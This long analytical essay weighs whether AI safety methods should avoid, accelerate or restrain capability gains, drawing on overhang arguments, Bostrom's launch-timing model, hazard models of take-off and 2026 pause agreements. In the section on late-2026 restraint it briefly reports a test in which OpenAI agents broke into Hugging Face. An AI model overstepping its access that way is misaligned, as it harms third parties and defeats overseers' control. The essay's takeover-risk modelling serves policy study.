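The ratio clearly favours A, but B may still be the better project. At threefold progress a year, A brings AI forward by about three days and B by about four and a half months. Even with the stricter count, B offers seven more points of safety than A while bringing AI forward by a little over four months more, which some people would consider a good trade. The ratio also gives absurd results when the capability gain is zero, because even a trivial safety improvement then makes it infinite.

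A critic of the rule made a similar complaint, preferring ten units of safety with one of capability to one unit of safety with none. The critic wanted to subtract the harm of acceleration from the safety benefit instead of dividing one by the other. A supporter replied that researchers who weigh such trade-offs are likely to deceive themselves, because incentives and competition favour capability. A simple rule against capability gains might therefore lead to better decisions, even if it sometimes excludes a good project.

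Avoiding capability gains does nothing to get a safer method adopted. If projects A and B both have an alignment tax of 1.2 and a switching cost of 1.2, the lower limit is 1.44, so developers would adopt B but not A. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the real example of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. The network becomes harder to fool, but it is less accurate on ordinary inputs and considerably more expensive to train. The method easily passes their test for avoiding capability gains, but they acknowledge that most image classifiers in use were not trained this way. In their checklist, they treat a large sacrifice of capability as a sign that a method may not be viable without firm regulations.

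### When partial understanding is worse than none

In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a user called Raemon suggested that a little understanding of AI might be more dangerous than none. Perhaps opaque AI can never reach general intelligence, while moderately well-understood designs can reach it without being reliable enough to align. This risk could apply even to capability gains that come from understanding AI better, as Olah hoped, though such gains seem easier to accept.

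Suppose understanding runs from 0 to 100, building AGI requires 40, and making it safe requires 70. At 30, nobody can build AGI. Raising understanding to 50 lets people build it but not make it safe, while raising it to 80 lets them do both. A medium gain is then worse than either no gain or a large one. The inequality t × s < g < U implies nearly the opposite, that the best gains are in the middle.

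Hubinger doubted that opaque methods would always fall short. He noted that evolution produced general intelligence by blind search and that opaque machine learning was already quite powerful, though he granted that reaching AGI without understanding might be much harder. He also thought that more transparency would probably improve the chance of aligning a system, but nobody yet knew by how much. The progress of language models since 2019 supports his view of opaque methods, but it does not rule out a weaker version of Raemon's worry, in which partial understanding merely brings dangerous AI sooner.

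Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety, rejected Raemon's framing of the problem. He argued that in most of science and engineering, people make useful things that do what they want by understanding the parts and combining them deliberately. Things put together at random either fail or have unintended effects. AI looks like an exception only because outsiders don't see the random attempts that fail. He thought it followed fairly directly that better understanding is good, even if it brings AGI sooner.

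Raemon replied that he still thought it moderately likely that partial understanding of AI is worse than none. Shah answered in the comments that this effect is less direct and requires more assumptions. The direct effect of understanding AI better is that people are more likely to build systems that do what they want. For the harm to outweigh this benefit, there must be a range of understanding in which people can build capable but unsafe AI, and the world must currently be below that range. Shah gives an argument much less weight with each extra step it needs.

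Shah also thought that if Raemon's argument were true, there would be no chance of solving alignment, because people would reach the dangerous range first and die. The best response might then be to increase understanding as fast as possible and hope to skip the range, or to work in secret and publish only after learning how to make AI both capable and safe. Shah considered these strange conclusions a reason to distrust the argument. He admitted that his view would be much less accurate if AI capabilities jumped suddenly.

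This exception matters because Shah was unusually optimistic about gradual progress. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* reports that he saw a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, largely because he expected development to be gradual and researchers to correct problems as they appeared. His claim that Raemon's argument leaves no hope also assumes that nobody can stop at the edge of the dangerous range. If governments could halt development there, researchers would have time to gain the missing understanding. Shah also mentions secret research as an odd consequence, but Soares recommends something close to it.

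### If safety researchers hold back

Unsafe methods will keep advancing whether or not safety researchers contribute to them. This may be one reason most alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey rejected a strict ban on work that might advance capabilities.

Holding back may also gain very little time. The critic of the ratio estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored their effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, or about five weeks over ten years. Even 10% more people working directly on capabilities might add only about 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and computing power matters so much. Both estimates are rough guesses. Another commenter thought safety researchers had an unusually large share of the best ideas, such as RLHF. The critic answered that the field already had plenty of clever ideas,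 and that safety-minded researchers had mainly accelerated it by deliberately training larger models such as GPT-3.

The estimate concerns capability gains that are side effects of safety work. A safer method designed to outcompete the dominant one would be a deliberate advance. The critic considered deliberate advances a much more plausible source of acceleration. Someone could therefore reject a strict ban on side effects and still oppose building a more capable method for the sake of safety.

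Those who favour restraint answer that it helps even if others keep advancing capabilities. Soares and Bensinger argue that small delays add up even without any agreement between researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that capability research already has plenty of people, but safety research does not. Safety researchers can leave capability research to others and use the resulting systems when they need them.

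But these answers do not explain why developers would adopt a safer method. With g close to 1, they will switch only if t × s is less than 1. A commenter on Soares's argument asked why other companies and countries would use alignment techniques at all. One reply was that if aligned AI cost no more than unaligned AI, any extra benefit would persuade them. That could work for an inexpensive addition to existing systems, but the benefit of a different way of building AI would still have to outweigh the cost of switching.

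Soares has since changed his mind about what to ask for. In 2022 he wanted a worldwide break but didn't think it was achievable, so he appealed to individual researchers and labs. In a 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, he called for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. A halt would stop unsafe methods too, so nobody would need a more capable method to displace them. But it would need the support of governments that have so far let their labs continue.

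## The case for bringing capability forward to slow the take-off

Holding back AI capability now could make its later rise steeper. If researchers put off a discovery while manufacturers keep making chips, labs will have more computing power to exploit it once it is made. Some people conclude that AI should advance sooner, so that take-off starts earlier but lasts longer. On this view, even a capability gain with no safety benefit of its own may reduce the danger of a hard take-off.

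### How an overhang builds up

Suppose a new method can produce roughly human-level AI from 100 units of computing power, and a leading lab's supply triples every year. If someone discovers the method when the lab has 100 units, the first system is about as capable as a person, and the lab needs two years to get nine times as much computing power. In that time people can study the system, find its faults and pass laws about it. If the discovery comes two years later, the lab already has 900 units and can immediately train a much more capable system, so the same method takes AI much further past human level in one step. The upper limit, U, would therefore be lower for a method that arrives late.

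The example assumes that nothing else uses the extra computing power in the meantime. In practice, labs would use it for the methods they already had, so their systems would be more capable by then and the jump would be smaller. Overhang is therefore a better argument against a pause in all AI development while chip production continues than against withholding one method. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models that kind of pause. In its model, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months after two years. If someone then broke the agreement, the others might have half as long to respond.

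Using up an overhang now also helps less if it leads people to build more chips, because take-off then comes sooner without becoming any slower. Capability gains attract investment, as ChatGPT did, and some of that money buys computing power.

### Trading time before take-off for time during it

The fullest version of the argument is a 2023 post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* ("short timelines" means that AGI arrives soon). Its two writers tried to state OpenAI's position as strongly as they could, though neither worked there or fully accepted the argument. The argument has four steps.

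Proponents argue that a slow, continuous take-off is safer than a fast or abrupt one because it gives people time to respond and to coordinate once the danger is clear, and because capability never jumps far beyond existing safety measures. Labs can also use each generation of AI to help align the next, which works better if the generations are close in capability. One drawback is that more developers end up with powerful AI than if a single lab had jumped ahead.

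The writers also claim that a slow take-off is more likely if AGI arrives soon. They concede that a slow take-off after a long wait would be better still, but doubt that this option would remain available. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading labs, all of them Western, and most accepted that AI could be dangerous. Their need for computing power also made them easy to identify. A larger and more varied group would find it harder to slow down together. The writers also thought it plausible that the overhang was smaller then than it would be later, after advances in chips, a rush of investment or a temporary ban on large training runs.

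Part of this step is less convincing now. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have become serious competitors since 2023, so the easiest time to coordinate may already have passed.

The third step is that a month during take-off is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems, governments tend to legislate in response to things that already exist, and people adapt to a technology by living with it. One commenter guessed that algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to progress, so pausing AI for six months now would leave about three fewer months during take-off, because hardware would keep improving. By that estimate, the pause is a mistake only if a month during take-off is worth more than two months before it. Another commenter thought that for alignment research it was worth ten months before it. The ratio would be much lower for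 the sequential work that Soares worries about, since a few months of take-off can't replace years of thinking.

The last step in the argument is that people can get through such a take-off safely. Leading labs would slow down once a test revealed dangerous abilities, then use the time to agree on a longer slowdown or solve alignment. AI assistants would do much of the alignment research and people would check it, on the theory that checking it is much easier than doing it. Language models might also be unusually easy to align, because they learn a lot about human preferences from their training data. The writers had no technical background and said they understood this step least. Demski's worry about slop also applies here, since a lab could accept a plausible but wrong answer.

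The writers list the points on which they expect people to disagree. Their case fails or becomes much weaker if:

- alignment is too hard to solve in the time gained
- people can slow AI down without increasing the overhang, so there is no need to hurry
- sudden jumps in capability or chip supply will happen anyway
- future labs would be as cautious as the present ones
- the overhang is going to shrink by itself
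- even a clear demonstration of danger would not get developers to coordinate.

A commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow take-off, because take-off speed depends mostly on the technology. Labs that bring AGI forward may still get a fast one. The same commenter still favoured acceleration, after imagining two worlds. If alignment is hard and the technology allows a fast take-off, acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. If alignment is merely tricky and overhangs matter a lot, acceleration raises it from 5% to 50%. If both worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without. Nearly all of that difference comes from the commenter's guess that acceleration adds 45 percentage points in the second world, which is the benefit the argument was supposed to establish.

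### Advanced systems to study

*Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position*, a 2022 post by a former AI strategy researcher, makes the related argument that alignment researchers can't get far until they know what AGI will look like. The writer had left AI strategy because any paper might be worthless if one of its assumptions about AGI was wrong.

The post points out that safety researchers were already studying language models, which they could not have done before the rise of deep learning. If deep learning had arrived later and developed faster, they would have had less time for this work. The writer expected capability research to go more slowly at that time than it would later, with more computing power, leaving more time to turn each advance into progress on alignment.

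Capability research can also produce small, harmless examples of dangerous behaviour. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI instruction-following model, gave confident nonsense when it couldn't answer a question correctly. Developers wanted to fix this for commercial reasons, and what they learned might help with more serious deception later. The writer also suspected that an AI needs some understanding of other minds before it can want to help people rather than merely seem helpful. If so, some alignment work can't be done until AI is more capable.

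One person replied with Olah's point that researchers learn far more by looking inside a system than by trying out new designs, and added that most capability research consists only of trying out new designs. The writer answered that people have to build a system before they can look inside it.

A more damaging reply was that the overhang argument works only if more capability research now makes the later development of AGI more gradual. If the research only brings AGI forward by some years, the effect is the same as putting every alignment researcher to sleep for that long. This commenter expected AGI to come suddenly anyway, because he thought existing hardware was more than enough and only the right algorithms were missing. If he was right, looking for those algorithms sooner would set off the jump that bringing capability forward is meant to prevent.

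Another commenter imagined a choice between ten years until AGI, with the right kind of system available only for the last two, and six years with it available throughout. The options are equally good if a year without the system is worth half a year with it, and the longer wait is better if a year without it is worth more than that.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the same trade-off mathematically. Safety research may produce more knowledge per unit of effort when AI is more capable, but knowledge also loses value as AI changes. After a capability increase of ΔF, a fraction e^(−dΔF) of earlier knowledge remains useful, where d is the rate of loss. If d = ln 2, half survives an increase of one unit and a quarter survives two. Suppose that research also becomes twice as productive over those two units. An hour of work done at the end then contributes eight times as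 much to the safety of the final system as an hour done at the start. But learning later is not always better, because waiting leaves the earlier systems unprotected.

The argument was probably stronger before 2022. One commenter thought so even then, for much the same reason as Soares.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion but from a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He therefore compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

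In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which raises life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x must be below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

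Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people keep dying in the meantime. The best time to launch is when another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than the year's deaths would cost. The model gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
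| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10% fall reduces a 50% risk to 45%. The longest waits mostly occur at intermediate rates of safety progress, because very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress makes it hardly worthwhile.

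Some results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, an immediate launch is best again, but adding a moderate aversion to risk makes the best wait 4.4 years.

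Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more elaborate version, in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then test the real system and use its abilities in their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about the first four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. He chose these rates as illustrations rather than estimating them from data.

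In one of the model's scenarios, AGI is five years away, and extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year through safety research until AGI exists. The best plan in the model is then to pause for 1.3 years before deployment. If AGI were available immediately, the best plan would be to take it, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch five years earlier, even though the model's rates imply that this raises the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%. At a starting risk of 80%, launching earlier is no longer worthwhile.

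Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning move quickly to AGI, then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully. He adds that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy. A pause might come too early, push development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. It might also create an overhang if hardware and algorithms kept improving.

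Overhang appears only in this list of dangers, because the model doesn't include take-off. Risk in the model depends on how much safety research people have done, and is the same whether capability jumps suddenly or rises gradually. The model therefore supports reaching AGI earlier, but it doesn't show that doing so would slow take-off, and it sets no upper limit on a capability gain.

The advice to pause is also harder to follow than the advice to hurry. Bostrom most favors having a leading developer pause by itself and use up its lead, but he puts current leads at a few months. That might cover the four months of fastest safety progress, but probably not the following year. A developer could therefore hurry to AGI as advised and then be unable to pause for long without being overtaken.

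### Objections to the model

Counting only existing people changes the results a lot. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which Bostrom describes as taking the impersonal perspective, finds that humanity could rationally accept risks of a few percent. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

A reader tested this by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's basic formula is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. Adding this small concern for future people roughly doubles the wait, to nearly 20 years, and cuts the risk to about 6%.

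In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another reader objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, and said he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more complex ethics, not the whole truth, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also noted that people care about their ageing parents, which is a reason to hurry.

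A harsher critic wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that voters and governments care little about people who may live thousands of years from now, and not much about foreigners alive today. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and it matters because the only harm from extinction included in the model is the deaths of people now alive.

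Someone else pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that 97% is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, not a risk he calls acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance.

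The mathematician Olle Häggström admires Bostrom's earlier work but finds this paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom had told an earlier critic that people can study the consequences of a choice separately from the question of who should make it. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's objection to acting on it.

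Critics also wanted the model to include other ways of extending life. If medicine lowered the death rate to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause in one of his scenarios would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. He does not estimate how likely such a medical advance is. He agreed in the comments that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress had been slow so far.

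### How AI companies have used the argument

OpenAI made the argument part of its public strategy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that many at OpenAI thought short timelines and a slow take-off were the safest combination. His reasons were easier coordination, a smaller overhang and more time to solve safety problems by experiment. In another 2023 text, Altman and two colleagues suggested that developers might later agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

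In early 2024, news outlets reported that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums to expand chip production. Critics replied that this would undercut OpenAI's own safety strategy, because more chips would mean a larger overhang for any later breakthrough.

Anthropic has relied more on the argument, made in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), that some safety problems appear only in large models, so safety researchers need access to the most capable ones. This is a reason to keep up with the frontier but not necessarily to push it forward, and Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not want to speed up progress. But a company that must sell competitive models to pay for its research may find it hard to do one without the other. Häggström reads Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as insisting that pushing capability forward is the only way to go.

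Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, announced that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. It planned to go straight to superintelligence without releasing products first. That would give its researchers advanced systems to study, but governments and the public would not get the gradual exposure that OpenAI's argument depends on. In late 2025, Sutskever said he now considered gradual release more important than he used to.

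By September 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to pace frontier AI development, and Altman said he agreed. Their position is hard to reconcile with a general argument for speed, but it fits Bostrom's advice if they believe AGI is close.

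## The case for restraining unsafe methods instead of outcompeting them

If laws, treaties or agreements between companies restrain unsafe methods, a safer method no longer has to outperform them. Safety researchers could then work on a method that is slower, weaker or more expensive and still expect developers to use it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, uses the term *capability restraint* for slowing or stopping AI development for the sake of safety.

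### How a rule lowers the lower limit

A developer compares a safer method with the best unsafe alternative, and a rule can make that alternative less attractive. Let c be the factor by which a rule reduces what developers can gain from unsafe methods, with c = 1 if there is no rule. A developer then switches to the safer method if g/t is greater than s/c, so the lower limit on g falls from t × s to t × s / c.

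In the earlier example, with an alignment tax of 2 and a switching cost of 1.5, the lower limit is 3 without a rule. If a rule makes unsafe methods ten times less useful, the limit falls to 0.3, so developers would adopt a method with a gain of 0.5, which is worse than the dominant one even before the tax. A rule can also create an acceptable range where there was none. With t = 4, s = 3 and U = 10, the lower limit of 12 is above U, but a rule with c = 2 lowers it to 6.

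*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, gives an example of such a method. Companies would have a reason to agree on "10x less-efficient but safer AI algorithms" if the government capped the risk each company may run. For an after-tax gain of 0.1 and a switching cost of 1.5, c would have to exceed 15.

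But many proposed rules leave c at 1. A limit on computing power, for example, slows safe and unsafe methods equally, so each developer still picks whichever performs best. The limit gives researchers more time to improve the safer method, but it doesn't make that method competitive while it is weaker.

### Why a rival might agree

Carlsmith points out that safety research takes time. If developers can't make the next generation of AI safe before they build it, somebody has to slow down or everyone may die. He thinks the case for at least having the option to slow down, which he calls building the brakes, is quite strong. Slowing down is easier because advanced AI needs a lot of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which governments could control.

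The usual objection is that waiting is too risky for any country. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this reasoning as a table of payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

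They reject these payoffs because racing also endangers the winner. The winner might lose control of its own AI, or a rival might go to war to stop it from winning. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They think racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but that no rival is certain to, and that a country can influence what its rival does.

In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you should too, but if it holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Holding back is then better as long as you value a shared future more than about 56% as much as one your country leads, counting extinction as zero. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, so assuming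 that the rival will cheat can cause the race. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing would undermine the prospects of technical safety research. If a lab can't slow down without losing the race, it gets little use from a test that finds its model dangerous or from a safer method that takes six months longer. Some safety research escapes this problem, since labs adopted RLHF without being required to because it made their products better. But the problem affects any result that a lab can't act on without falling behind, including every safer method below the lower limit.

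Restraint is also of little use unless the extra time goes into safety research. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to largely give up technical work and campaign for restraint. He also grants that restraint can do harm. International restraint in particular tends to concentrate power over AI, it may give ground to authoritarian states, and a badly run attempt could cause a political backlash or build up an overhang. He thinks these harms could outweigh the benefits even while a serious risk from misaligned AI remains.

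### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026 the same nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a plan for international restraint. It describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and it is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

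As *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises the plan, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies may train models only in audited centres. Companies also publish their research, and Kokotajlo told Axios they should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

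*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a stricter agreement on behalf of MIRI. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research until development could continue without risks such as human extinction. People could keep using today's safe AI applications.

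The AI Futures Project's August proposals are for the United States alone, and it suggests starting with the simplest. The government could:

- pause capability research for a time, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- require companies to use at least 70% of it for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capability research
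- allow companies to use AI in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier
- cap the risk each company may run, as estimated by outside assessors.

The publication requirement deals with the problem that regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research. A company that did capability research under the safety quota would pay for it and then have to share the results with its rivals.

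Of the four, only the cap on risk directly rewards a company for choosing a safer method, so only the cap raises c. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a full-speed take-off has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and capping the risk at about 1% a month for each of three companies lowers that chance to around 40%. The AI Futures Project calls even 1% a month enormously high. For comparison, American regulators allow aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

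The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits would be good once AI can fully automate programming. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen fall between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether strict limits would be good now.

### Danger per step and danger per month

Slowing down gives people more time to prepare, but it also means living longer with dangerous AI. The economist Li Gan modeled this trade-off in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). In the model, take-off begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over that period.

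The model has two sources of danger. *Step hazard*, k, is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it counts per unit of capability gained. *State hazard*, h, is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it counts per month. If capability rises by v a month and S is the stock of safety knowledge, the total danger per month is:

**λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)**

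Adding this up over the take-off gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

At full speed, a lab spends half its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and the rest on customers. Take-off lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, to which step and state hazard contribute equally. Progress accelerates so much that half the rise in capability and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months. A year of safety research cuts all later danger by 64%. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's example, so the results depend on its judgements and don't test them.

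Going more slowly doesn't change the number of steps, so it reduces step hazard only if safety knowledge grows between them. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would always increase the total risk, because state hazard rises with every extra month. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stretch of the take-off has a step hazard of 0.1 and a state hazard of 0.1, for a total of 0.2. A lab that takes twice as long over it doubles the state hazard, which raises the total to 0.3. If the lab has also done an extra year of safety research beforehand, and that research cuts both hazards by about 63%, the total falls to 0.11. With only three extra months of research at the same rate, the total is 0.23, which is worse than not slowing down. The lab breaks even at a little under five months, ignoring whatever it learns during the stretch itself.

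In the model, step hazard depends only on the capability gained, so a large jump is no more dangerous than many small steps with the same total gain, except that it gives people no chance to learn along the way. The model therefore has no point at which a take-off becomes hard, and it gives no value for U.

### One lab's restraint against a common rule

Gan also compares labs that choose their own speed with labs under a common rule that maximises their joint value, taking the danger into account. The results for three labs are:

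| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One nearly stops, two race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All race, but spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The unlimited rule lengthens take-off from 18 months to 69. The rule has to be drastic because computing power keeps doubling every six months, so halving the share of it used for research delays the end of take-off by only about four months.

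Racing labs go so fast mainly because of the prize for commercial leadership. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Of that, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.0025 from ordinary impatience. Under the common rule, only impatience counts. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, so the speed of the race is an assumption of the model rather than a result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest matters less.

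Publication could replace a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing also helps foreign rivals, which this version of the model excludes.

### When a foreign rival keeps going

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country, six months behind the leader, which initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for a year and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If it uses the year only to serve customers, the chance is still 71%. If both countries pause and do safety research, the chance is 27% with a one-year pause, 7% with two years and 2.3% with three.

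These figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes its take-off. If the second country still has to go through its own take-off, the chance of catastrophe is 79% after a two-year joint pause, compared with 99% in a race. Much of the benefit of a pause therefore depends on whether the first country can protect the world from the second country's AI.

Some rules that reduce the risk from the leading country's own AI raise global risk when a rival keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% when the rival is ignored, but raises global risk from 80% to 97%. Restricting AI research to older models raises global risk to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of take-off, which lets the rival catch up and leaves two countries with extremely dangerous systems at once. Limiting capability research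 to 5% of computing power throughout, with 25% for safety, spreads the delay more evenly and lowers global risk to 41%.

This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's preference for the ceiling, which it favors because the ceiling slows AI late in take-off, when smarter systems could do more of the safety research. The model leaves out this advantage by assuming that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge at every level of capability. The ceiling would look better if late research were much more productive, though a rival could still catch up.

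### How far restraint had gone by late 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is much like Carlsmith's brakes.

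Some labs then paused parts of their work. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Both steps followed a July test in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses show that leading companies can stop for a while, but each company decided for itself, and its rivals were not required to pause too.

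According to the news agency ANI, Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limits on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Gan adds that the audits could reduce risk by improving safety work. The accord also leaves c at about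 1 unless auditors can stop a company from using an unsafe method.

### Cheating, power and rivals outside the agreement

A government that agrees to pause may secretly continue. Inspectors can count chips and audit data centres, but thorough monitoring is expensive, and the longer a pause lasts, the more chips accumulate and the faster a cheating country could catch up. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, monitoring is worth its cost to both countries for the first 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the countries also commit to equal safety research, the original limit rises to 25.5 months.

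These dates depend on invented payoffs for each country, but they all fall well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan. The comparison is rough because the modelled pause comes at the start of take-off and the planned one near the end. Monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating may also be far from reliable. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheating country in time is enough to make cheating unattractive, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

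Power is a harder problem because the rules that favour safer methods are themselves open to pressure and abuse. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would put pressure on whoever judges which methods are safe, and that a malicious government could use those judgements to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse because it applies equally to every leading company, but it doesn't help a safer method that is less efficient. Carlsmith doubts that an international body with the powers of a world government would be desirable, even if it made AI much safer. The 2040 plan is meant to avoid such a concentration of power by keeping several companies in several countries at the frontier and making their research public.

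Critics also ask what happens if China doesn't join. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if those companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying them. The United States could use that year for safety work and speed up again if China came close. It could also improve security, because a rival might now be able to steal a superhuman system soon after an American company builds it. These measures would provide a year or so at most, far less than the decades an international agreement could provide.

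The old lower limit, t × s, also still applies in a country outside the agreement. Developers at home might adopt a safer method with a gain of 0.5 because the law penalises the alternatives, but developers abroad would ignore the method. If the agreement collapsed, developers at home would have the same reason to return to unsafe methods, and might have a lot of unused computing power to run them on. To discourage a collapse, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centres.

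One critic of the 2040 plan objects that its rules mostly cover large data centres and leave researchers free to publish, so somebody may discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Defenders reply that most algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, and that companies have less reason to look for breakthroughs they can't keep secret. If the critic is right, a safer method with a very large capability gain would be dangerous to publish even under the agreement, because people outside the audited data centres could use it, with or without its safety features.

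## How much better a safer method must be to be adopted

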